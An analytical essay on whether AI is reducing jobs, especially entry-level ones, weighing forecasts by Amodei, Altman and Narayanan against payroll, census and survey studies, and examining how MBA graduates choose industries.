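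Amodei expects new companies to remove whatever delay is left. He allows that adoption will take years in some places, and says his range of one to five years accounts for this. But he expects startups to sell tools that help old firms adopt AI, and says they may take customers from those that still don't change, while employing far fewer people. This is very close to Altman's account of why it is a good time to found a company. Students who follow Altman's advice to start companies could therefore contribute to the job losses Amodei forecasts. For example, if a startup of five people takes the business of a firm with 500, the five founders succeed but there are 495 fewer jobs.

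Startups probably can't do this equally fast in every industry. A new company can sell a cheaper marketing tool within weeks, but it can't open a hospital or a bank without licenses, and large customers may wait years before trusting it. So Amodei is more convincing about marketing and software than about medicine.

The other disagreement is about whether new jobs will appear as fast as old ones disappear. If AI displaces a steady share of workers each year, the extra unemployment is roughly that share multiplied by the average number of years displaced workers take to find another job. If AI displaces 2% of workers a year and each takes six months to find another job, unemployment rises by one percentage point. If it displaces 6% a year and each takes a year, unemployment rises by six points, enough to take the US from about 4% to Amodei's 10%, even though every displaced worker finds another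 job.

So Amodei could be right about several years of unemployment even if people eventually find new jobs, as they have in the past. Only a forecast of lasting unemployment requires the stronger claim that AI will also do the new jobs. Narayanan expects AI mainly to amplify what people can do, which would keep the number displaced each year low. Altman's newer view, that many old jobs will survive in altered form, is safer than his earlier one because it doesn't require millions of people to switch occupations quickly.

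### What the economy shows so far

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity would jump because the same output would need fewer hours, but it has not jumped. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

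This rules out mass displacement so far, but not a smaller effect. If unemployment had risen from 4.2% to 10% while output held steady, output per hour would have jumped by about 6%, which would be too large to miss. But Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. A million jobs is about 0.6% of US employment, so even if AI were doing all of that work, productivity would rise by only about 0.6%, which normal fluctuations could hide.

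The income figures fit Amodei's forecast better. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Workers' share would fall if firms were replacing people with software, but it would also fall if makers of AI chips earned huge profits and nobody lost a job. Because productivity growth has been ordinary, replacement by software explains less of the fall than it seems to.

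Good figures on how firms use AI are harder to find. Amodei complains that governments lack detailed, frequent data on it. The most striking figure comes from his own company, Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in October 2026. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, which fits Altman's description of jobs that survive in altered form. But a company that makes AI will adopt it unusually early, and one that is growing fast has little reason to cut staff, so Anthropic is a poor guide to what will happen at an insurer, for example.

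Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government revised its August and September figures up by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). This is evidence that a collapse hasn't begun, and Amodei doesn't say it has. All three forecasts allow for an ordinary-looking labor market at the end of 2026. They differ much more about 2028 to 2030, but students have to make career choices before then.

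### Choosing a career under each forecast

Someone who believes Amodei's forecast should want to earn and save soon, avoid large debts and own part of a business if possible. Moving between finance, consulting and law would offer little protection, because Amodei expects AI to affect all three at once. Narayanan says that if AI will replace everything people do within a few years, the right response may be to build wealth before one's skills become irrelevant, and that many people in Silicon Valley have chosen this strategy.

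He recommends building skills instead, especially ones that complement AI, along with taste, judgment and initiative. If AI amplifies people, those who chased money will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. But someone who spends five years learning skills that AI then makes worthless will have neither savings nor a useful skill. If Altman's forecast is right, an ordinary office career remains reasonable.

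Whether an expensive degree is worth the money depends partly on which forecast is right. Suppose an MBA costs $250,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises a graduate's pay by $50,000 a year. Ignoring tax and interest, a student who graduates in 2028 would break even in 2033, after five years of work. That is fine if Narayanan is right, but the student will quite possibly lose money if Amodei is. Someone who can't tell which forecast to believe has good reason to give extra weight to choices that bring benefits soon, such as a job that pays decently and teaches something difficult.

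That job may be hard to get. McCrory found that people with more expertise in their field get better results from AI, which supports Narayanan's advice to build skills. But he also noted that hiring of young workers had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI, and those are often the jobs where beginners used to gain that expertise.

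## What AI has done to entry-level jobs so far

American employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though total employment has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. The three Stanford researchers first released the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026. They follow a fixed set of firms month by month from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time.

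The researchers sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Software development and customer service rank high, while cleaning and manual labor rank low. They then compare employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no such gap. Their employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so employers still wanted the work done, or at least still wanted experienced workers.

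Most of the change came through hiring. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, but firms replaced fewer of those who left. People already at a firm may therefore notice nothing, even while students and other applicants face much worse odds. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

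Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use AI in them, using Anthropic data that classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mostly work with the model. This is the best evidence in the paper that AI has something to do with the decline, because there is no obvious reason a general downturn in office work would divide occupations this way. However, the evidence depends on Claude's own classification of its conversations, and Claude's users are not typical workers.

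In August 2026 Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which quotes a Washington Post interview. He called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and warned that companies that don't hire juniors will lack experienced people later. His view of overall employment is close to Altman's, but he is much less optimistic about the people Altman was advising.

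### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

The 19% figure is a simple comparison, and it could mislead if young people in exposed jobs happen to work for firms that are doing badly. So the researchers also compare jobs inside the same firm in the same month. For each age group, they fit a model of the form

expected workers = exp(*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* depends on the firm and the exposure group, *b* on the firm and the month, and *c* on the exposure group and the month. The first term allows for some firms always having more programmers than others. The second absorbs anything that changes all of the firm's employment in that age group by the same proportion, such as a lost contract. The third is the one of interest, since it measures how exposed jobs changed compared with the least exposed jobs in the same firm.

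Suppose a retailer employs 100 young warehouse workers and 100 young customer service agents. If sales slump and it cuts both groups to 90, the model attributes the whole fall to the firm. If it cuts the warehouse workers to 90 and the agents to 80, the model measures a further 11% fall in the number of agents, because 80 is 11% less than 90.

The evidence from this stricter test has weakened since the first version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With the same rules for including firms, the estimated fall for the most exposed group then shrank by more than half, to about 5%. An estimate that far from zero would turn up about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. For the second most exposed group, the fall is about 12% and much less likely to be due to chance. With looser rules, the two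 figures are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant. The second most exposed group did worse than the most exposed one, which counts slightly against the AI explanation.

The headline gap was 13% in the first release, 16% in the November 2025 version and 19% in August 2026, but these figures aren't all directly comparable. The first two came from the same-firm comparison and the third from the simple one. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, the researchers acknowledge that the same-firm estimates now depend more on how they set up the test. They also say they haven't established how much of the gap AI caused.

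### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do, whether or not a firm uses it. The Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger therefore looked for firms that had adopted it. Their paper, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), combines LinkedIn résumés with job postings to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs, because adopters tend to be large.

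Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break in trend. The fall in junior employment again came mostly from less hiring, and the jobs most exposed to AI accounted for much of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that adopters were dropping AI-exposed tasks from their job advertisements for juniors, which is direct evidence of how the work changed.

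The timing of the fall is odd, though, because in early 2023 ChatGPT was a few months old and couldn't do a junior analyst's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, since it is cheaper not to hire someone than to fire them two years later. If so, some of the fall came from firms' forecasts rather than from what AI could already do, and it could reverse if those forecasts were wrong. It had not reversed in the ADP firms by mid-2026.

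Their measure misses firms where employees use AI without an official project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. More seriously, a comparison between firms can't give a national total. If an adopter hires nine fewer juniors and a competitor hires those nine instead, the comparison shows a large gap even though no junior jobs were lost. Even if none of the juniors whom adopters didn't hire finds work elsewhere, a 9% fall at firms with 16% of the jobs removes only about 1.4% of junior jobs, assuming adopters employ a typical share of juniors.

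They also found that juniors from mid-ranking universities saw the largest declines, while those from the most and least prestigious ones saw smaller declines. Altman limited his optimism to people with high potential and drive. The Stanford students in his audience seem to have been less affected than most graduates, but that may have more to do with their university's prestige than with their drive.

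### Checks against government data

ADP's data overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, so it is worth checking whether other data show the same pattern.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers. The records don't include occupations, so the paper compares industries within each state. In the fifth of state-industry combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The number of hires dropped almost at once. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a percentage of a smaller workforce. If a firm used to hire 20 people a year into a group of 100 and now hires 16 into a group of 80, its hiring rate is still 20%, but it hires four fewer people.

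Household surveys show a weaker pattern. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, found some correlation between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP figures with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. At ages 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

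Most of that disagreement comes from schools, hospitals and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Many business graduates want to enter these industries. So the ADP figures probably exaggerate the problem for young Americans in general, but not for a 23-year-old applying to banks and consulting firms.

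Results from other countries are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites Swedish research that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations, and a study of 110 economies that found online postings for exposed jobs fell relative to others. Other studies it cites, including work by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models arrived.

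### Why the totals barely move

The most reassuring study comes from Denmark, where the government keeps unusually complete records of pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to those records. They found that adopting AI had virtually no effect on earnings or hours, according to FAI's *The Bottom Rung*. The measurement is very good, and Danish workers adopted AI early. But the study dates from 2025, and a survey of employed people is a poor way to find people who were never hired.

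The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks how fast the mix of US occupations is changing and compares this with earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its 2025 report alongside their own finding that jobs exposed to AI have not seen widespread losses overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no clear link between AI and total employment. It adds that some groups were hurt. For example, four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one freelance platform were earning 5.2% less.

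This is all consistent with a large effect on beginners. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, including 400 juniors. Each spends four years as a junior, so the company normally hires 100 a year. Then it cuts that number to 80.

| | New hires a year | Juniors employed | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| After one year | 80 (−20%) | 380 (−5%) | 3,980 (−0.5%) |
| After four years | 80 (−20%) | 320 (−20%) | 3,920 (−2%) |

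An applicant's chances fall by a fifth immediately, but the number of juniors takes four years to fall by as much. This delay may be one reason the ADP gap keeps widening. Total employment falls by half a percent in the first year, which ordinary growth elsewhere in the company could easily hide.

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so exposed young workers were less than 6% of the total. If their jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment, which grew by about 6%, would be about 1.2% higher. A change of that size would hardly affect an index of the whole country's occupations or the national unemployment rate, especially if many of those young people found other work.

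Job advertisements are a more direct challenge, because they are about hiring. The University of Maryland and LinkUp, a company that collects job listings, counted 155 million American postings since 2018. The share aimed at new graduates rose from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6% in late 2025, 凤凰网 reports. There were 532,000 such postings in the last quarter of 2025, 63% more than in early 2018, and even in computing and mathematics the increase was 55%.

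This is evidence against the idea that entry-level jobs are disappearing, but it is weaker than it looks. Even though the share rose, there were fewer openings for graduates in late 2025 than in late 2022 if total postings fell by more than about 7% over that period. The comparison with early 2018 includes several years of growth before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what happened afterward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

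*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, compared postings by exposure to AI instead of by seniority. It found that hiring had slowed overall since late 2022, with little sign of a separate fall in exposed occupations. But if firms stopped seeking junior workers and still sought senior ones, a count that combines the two would obscure much of the change.

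### Interest rates, over-hiring and a decline that came early

ChatGPT's effect on entry-level jobs is hard to measure because its release followed three other changes, any of which could have hurt young office workers. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had just finished a hiring spree, and many offices had gone partly remote.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the alternative explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. It uses only firms that were in the data from 2018.

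| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation. Higher rates should have hurt occupations with little exposure to AI, such as those in construction, which is very sensitive to rates. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. However, the measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it might miss some of the damage to office work. Tucker used a different method and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 to monetary policy. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at firms adopting AI respond unusually to surprise changes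 in rates. The evidence suggests interest rates may have contributed but were not the main cause.

Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 is a good explanation for what happened at many technology companies, but it doesn't explain the rest. The Stanford researchers' estimate is essentially unchanged when they drop computer occupations and only slightly smaller when they drop technology firms. Their same-firm comparison also accounts for companies that hired too many people in every department, and Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with other juniors in the same industry. None of these designs rules out that firms in many industries hired too many juniors specifically for exposed jobs.

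The early start of the decline is harder to dismiss. Frank and colleagues make this case in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). In the ADP data, exposed jobs for young workers gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020. They had lost those 13 points by November 2022 and have since lost about 17 more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, which is a fair point. But on this measure, the decline continued after ChatGPT without speeding up. The first loss took a little over two years, or roughly five and a half points a year, and the second took just over three and a half years, or a little under five points a year.

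Tucker's hiring figures show that job gains for young workers fell suddenly, compared with those for older workers in the same industries, when an effect from AI would be expected. But some of Tucker's estimates show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic. The cautious conclusion is probably that something else started the decline and AI helped to prolong it.

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, raise a further objection in *Looking for the Ladder*. They argue that postings for AI-exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022 and that junior and senior postings then fell together. They also point out that if firms slow all hiring equally, the number of 40-year-old employees barely changes, but the number aged 22 to 25 falls quickly because fewer new hires replace those who turn 26. The effect is larger in exposed jobs because they more often require a degree, so more people enter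 them at 22 or later. Google sells AI and has an interest in avoiding blame for the decline, but the arithmetic is right.

This doesn't fully explain the gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar one in jobs that people enter without a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. A national hiring slowdown also can't easily explain why juniors did worse at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't. Adopters are larger and may differ in other ways, which weakens that comparison, although junior employment at the two kinds of firm moved together for years beforehand.

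Remote work remains a serious alternative explanation for the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used résumés and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found the opposite, that the link with AI exposure remained while the link with remote work disappeared. Both data sets are large and the methods are similar, so neither result should be treated as conclusive.

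Of the other explanations, education most weakens the case that AI caused the gap, because allowing for it cuts the estimate in half. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or employers may just want fewer graduates. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Almost no occupation that employs mainly graduates has low exposure to AI, so the effects of AI and education are very hard to separate. The true effect in these firms could lie between the two figures or outside them, and 18 or 19% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

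### Unemployment among recent graduates

The unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.2% in the New York Fed's latest quarterly update, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), published on November 10. The New York Fed defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Among those with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, meaning their jobs don't usually require a degree.

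Unemployment among graduates was about 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, and underemployment was 42.5%, its highest since 2020, the New York Fed reported. In the first quarter of 2026, unemployment was still 5.7% and underemployment had fallen to 41.5%, according to Quartz (2026). Fewer graduates are out of work now than at the start of the year, but more of those working have jobs that don't require a degree.

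New U.S. college graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) shows that this reversed in early 2019, and by June 2026 the gap was the widest on record. AI can't have caused the reversal, which happened almost four years before ChatGPT's release, but it may have widened the gap since.

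*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that unemployment has risen over three years among both young graduates and young workers who didn't go to college. Those who didn't go to college are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the institute doubts that AI is driving the rise. It blames a low rate of hiring across the economy.

The most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), also found no significant effect. It examined June through August 2026 because this might be the first summer when enough firms used AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate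 by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

They did find some evidence of a link with remote work, which the New York Fed has studied in more detail. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic, and the bank's researchers attribute 64% of the increase to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. New York Fed economist Natalia Emanuel wrote on the bank's blog that new graduates are harder to teach remotely, so firms with scattered teams prefer people who already know the job, according to CBS News. Remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the 0.6-point rise, which leaves little for AI to explain, at least on average up to 2025.

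But the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the job losses the payroll studies found. In the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses in exposed ones, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. A graduate who wanted to work in marketing but took a warehouse job counts toward the 42.5% underemployment rate, not the unemployment rate.

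## Whether MBA students choose yesterday's industries

Altman complains that MBA students chase what was cool five years ago. The figures business schools publish on where each class goes to work don't show a five-year lag. About half of the students who take jobs go into finance or consulting every year, and the rest mostly seem to follow current hiring and pay.

The table below gives percentages of the graduates who took jobs, not of the whole class. The Stanford figures come from Ethier's *Stanford MBA Jobs* (2025). The Harvard figures come from Ethier's *Nearly 1/4 Of Job-Seeking Class Of 2024 Harvard MBAs Couldn't Find Work* (2024) and, for the latest year, Bleizeffer's *Harvard Business School Class Of 2025 Jobs Report* (2025). MIT's business school, Sloan, publishes its own figures. Sloan's finance row adds up four categories, and its technology row covers only software and internet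 companies.

| Share of jobs taken (%) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: finance | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 38 | 37 | 33 |
| Stanford: consulting | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Stanford: technology | 24 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 24 | 22 | 35 |
| Harvard: finance | 29 | 34 | 35 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 34 |
| Harvard: consulting | 21 | 24 | 23 | 26 | 25 | 18 | 21 |
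| Harvard: technology | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| MIT: finance | 19 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 22 | 18 |
| MIT: consulting | 31 | 31 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| MIT: software and internet | 29 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 18 |

In every Harvard MBA class from 2014 to 2025, between 50% and 60% of the graduates who took jobs went into finance or consulting. Both industries were popular with MBA students long before that, so Altman could more fairly have complained that students always choose the same ones.

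Technology's share varies more. At Stanford it was close to 30% during the hiring spree of 2020 to 2022, fell to 22% after the layoffs and then jumped to 35% in 2025, the highest since at least 2013. Technology jobs were also cool in 2020, so the jump alone could fit Altman's complaint, but Stanford GSB's *Employment Outcomes* attributes a surge in enterprise technology (mostly business software) to "hiring in AI-related organizations". That puts the students about two and a half years behind the release of ChatGPT, rather than five years behind the trend.

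The jump also involved few people. Stanford's Class of 2025 had 426 graduates. Of these, 63% looked for a job, and 81% of those who looked accepted one within three months. That is about 217 people, so a rise of 13 percentage points is about 28 people.

MIT's students don't fit either pattern. The share going into software and internet companies halved between 2019 and 2024, and much of the fall came in 2020 and 2021, when those companies were hiring heavily. Computer and electronics makers offset some of the fall, as their share of jobs rose from 1.3% in 2019 to 5.8% in 2025.

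The best evidence for Altman's view comes from private equity, the business of buying companies to resell them at a profit. Buyout deals peaked in 2021, but the share of graduates accepting jobs who went into private equity kept rising until 2024, from 14% to 20% at Stanford and from 15% to 19% at Harvard in two years. Harvard's share rose mostly because a smaller share of the later class had accepted jobs. As a share of the whole class, private equity went from 9.6% (15% of the 64% who had accepted a job) to 10.2% (19% of 54%).

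Pay explains more about which industries students choose. *12 Charts That Explain Why So Many Want A Harvard MBA* (Byrne, 2021) explains finance's popularity with "Just follow the money." Recent changes in pay and jobs also fit this explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, the median base salary of Harvard graduates in technology rose from $158,000 to $178,000, and technology's share of jobs rose from 16% to 22%. The median private equity bonus fell from $181,000 to $150,000, and that industry's share fell from 17% to 14%. Two industries over two years are limited evidence, though, and pay may have risen just because employers wanted more people.

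The share of Harvard MBA graduates starting companies also rose, from 8% in 2021 to 13% in 2023 and a record 17% in 2025, according to *Harvard MBA grads are landing jobs paying $184K* (Fore, 2025). Bleizeffer counts 155 founders in the Class of 2025. The method used above for Stanford gives about 110 classmates who took jobs in technology and about 105 in consulting. A lack of jobs probably isn't the main reason for the increase, because the share had already reached 13% in 2022, when 95% of job-seekers had offers (Clear Admit).

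The trend is the opposite at Stanford, where Altman was speaking. Stanford GSB (2023) reported that 19% of the Class of 2022 had launched a venture, but the share fell to 18% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. At MIT, the share was 11.1% in 2025, according to MIT Sloan's *2025–2026 MBA Employment Report* (2025).

### The Harvard MBA Indicator

Ray Soifer, a financial consultant with a Harvard MBA, turned a similar suspicion of business students into an investment rule. His Harvard MBA Indicator tracks the share of each Harvard class that enters "market-sensitive" work, such as investment banking, hedge funds and private equity. Under his rule, as White (2009) reports in *HBS Graduates Avoid Finance*, investors should sell stocks when the share is 30% or more and buy when it is 10% or less.

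According to mbaMission's *HBS Grads Head to Wall Street*, Soifer reasons that business students respond to incentives, so they crowd into finance when it is thriving. In his account they arrive at the top of a boom, whereas Altman says they arrive five years late. In both accounts, students may start their careers just as the jobs disappear.

The indicator has had some successes. It gave a buy signal in 1982, at the start of a very long rise in stocks, according to the Corporate Finance Institute's *Harvard MBA Indicator*. Hemel's *HBS Grads on Wall Street?* (2004) put the share at 26% in 2004, below the selling threshold, and stocks rose for another three years. The share had reached 37% when Shinewald's *Is the Harvard MBA Wall Street's Kiss of Death?* described Soifer's view that Wall Street was "bloated". It peaked at 41% for the Class of 2008, but by then stocks were already falling.

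The share then fell to 28% in 2009 and rose to 31 or 32% for the Class of 2010. Anyone who sold on that signal missed a decade in which American stocks roughly tripled. Harvard's published finance share, a measure close but not identical to Soifer's, was above 30% in nine of the 12 classes from 2014 to 2025, a period in which stocks also more than tripled.

Even the successes are weak evidence, because there are few of them. The high readings before 2008 all came from one boom, so they count as a single test. If history offers four clear turning points, someone flipping a coin would get all four right one time in 16, and Soifer could set his thresholds after seeing some of them. The rule also has no deadline, so a sell signal will look right if the investor waits long enough.

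A high share of graduates in finance is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that students are greedy or that they are frightened, and the two have very different implications for stocks. During the pandemic in 2020, finance and consulting rose from 50% to 58% of jobs taken by Harvard's MBA graduates because students "fled to the tried-and-true MBA industries" as other employers froze hiring, according to *Another Record MBA Pay Year At Harvard Business School* (Byrne, 2020).

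### Why students choose familiar employers

MBA students have to choose early. At IIM Bangalore, a leading Indian business school, all 608 participating first-year students got summer internship offers within four days in October 2026, and 50.7% of the offers were in consulting, according to Makhana Mornings' *MBA summer hiring offers a stronger signal from selected campuses* (2026). Business Today's *MBA placements now begin much before the actual hiring season* (2026) reports that Indian recruiters are hiring even earlier. Recruiting in the US is more spread out, but American consulting firms and banks also fill many of their internships during students' first year.

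That timetable suits employers that know months ahead how many people they will need. A consulting firm can promise 40 summer places in the fall, while a startup with eight months of cash doesn't know if it will exist by summer. Students who wait for a startup job have to turn down the offer they have, and the startup may never make one.

Debt makes this harder. A top MBA costs more than a quarter of a million dollars, according to *MBA Graduates From Top Schools Including Harvard, Northwestern, and Stanford* (Shibu, 2025). A student who borrows $150,000 of that at 8% interest over ten years repays about $1,800 a month. That is manageable on a consultant's $190,000 salary but nearly impossible for a founder with no salary. Some students have even less choice, because a former employer paid their fees on condition that they return.

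Large employers also hire in bulk, which makes them the easy option. At MIT, about 40% of the Class of 2025 joined 26 organizations. Brennan's *Announcing the 2025–2026 MBA Employment Report* says the school's activities produced 62.9% of offers. Bulk hiring also leaves students dependent on a few firms. For example, McKinsey cut its hires at Chicago's business school from 71 to 33.

A well-known employer also helps with the next job. Few recruiters can judge how well someone ran operations at a failed startup, but they all know roughly how hard it is to get into McKinsey. When MIT's graduates gave their main reason for accepting a job, 38.4% chose growth potential, the most common answer. Their answers may understate the role of prestige, since few people would tell their school that they chose a job for the employer's name.

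These are sensible reasons, and uncertainty about AI strengthens some of them. Suppose a student sees ten promising new fields and can't tell which one will succeed. Picking now gives a one in ten chance of being right. Two years in consulting might improve that to one in four, but the student would enter the field later. If the delay halves the reward, waiting is still better, because a quarter of half the reward is 12.5%, against 10% for picking now. If the delay cuts the reward by two thirds, picking now is better. A student who waits also earns two years of consulting salary.

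The argument is weakest in assuming that people leave after two years. The economist Paul Oyer found in a study of Stanford MBAs that people tend to stay in the kind of work they start in. A famous employer also isn't safe if AI can do much of its junior staff's work, as Amodei expects in consulting and finance.

### How recent classes have fared

Students have also had fewer job offers, which leaves them less room to be adventurous. At Harvard, the share of job-seekers with an offer three months after graduation fell from 96% in 2021 to 85% in 2024, then recovered to 90% in 2025. In 2025 the share was 90% at Stanford and 91% at MIT.

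Many other schools did worse. Yale's placement rate fell from 84.8% to 82.1% (Bleizeffer, *2025 MBA Jobs*, 2025), and the rate at Virginia's Darden school was 90.2%, its lowest in 11 classes (Bleizeffer, *Darden MBA Jobs Report 2025*, 2025). *MBA Grads From Top Schools Like Duke and Georgetown Are Struggling* (Small, 2026) reports that 21% of Duke graduates were still looking for work after three months, up from 5% in 2019. The share at Michigan rose from 4% to 15%. At Georgetown it rose from 8% to 25% over the same period, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Job Market Worsens, Outpacing Pandemic Levels*.

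Some of those still searching are choosy. A Harvard student Ethier quotes says classmates reject perfectly good jobs that look like a step down. But choosiness can't explain why the share of Georgetown students still searching tripled, unless students there became much choosier after 2019.

Foreign students have the least freedom to choose an industry. In an early 2026 survey of business school career offices, 83% reported fewer full-time openings for students without permanent US work authorization, up from 71% in 2024, according to Poets&Quants. These students often need an employer that will sponsor a visa, and a four-person startup is much less likely to do so than a bank.

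Evidence on employer demand for MBAs is mixed. The Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the main business school entrance exam, surveyed about 600 recruiters in 2026. According to Fore (2026), in *Gen Z's hiring hell is real*, one in three said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI, and the results suggest that an MBA may no longer be the way out of a poor job market that it once was. The one-in-three figure doesn't show how many jobs are involved, since a company that replaced one role counts the same as one that replaced 500. In The College Fix's *MBA students can still stand out in limited hiring market* (2026), a Drexel University employment study's author also sees limited demand for MBAs but thinks graduates with real skills can still stand out.

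Applications to US business schools fell 25%, even though graduates of the top programs still land median base salaries of at least $175,000, according to *Not even an MBA can save Gen Z and they know it* (Fore, 2026). The drop is striking in a weak job market, when people have usually gone back to school. The MBA itself may now be one of the things that were cool five years ago.

### AI as the fashionable choice

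The interviewer countered that AI is the cool thing now. That objection gets stronger with time, because students who began a two-year MBA in fall 2026 will graduate more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

Harvard MBA graduates already show signs of crowding into technology. Among those who joined startups, the share going to technology companies rose from 43% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Technology accounted for 22% of all jobs taken by Harvard graduates in 2025, the highest share since the dot-com boom. After that boom, the share didn't return to 20% until 2015, according to Dhoul, in *Harvard Business School*. An investor who thinks like Soifer might take the 2025 share as a warning, though only one earlier boom supports that reading. And because fewer Harvard graduates took jobs at all, technology hires were about 12% of the whole class in 2025, slightly less than in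 2021.

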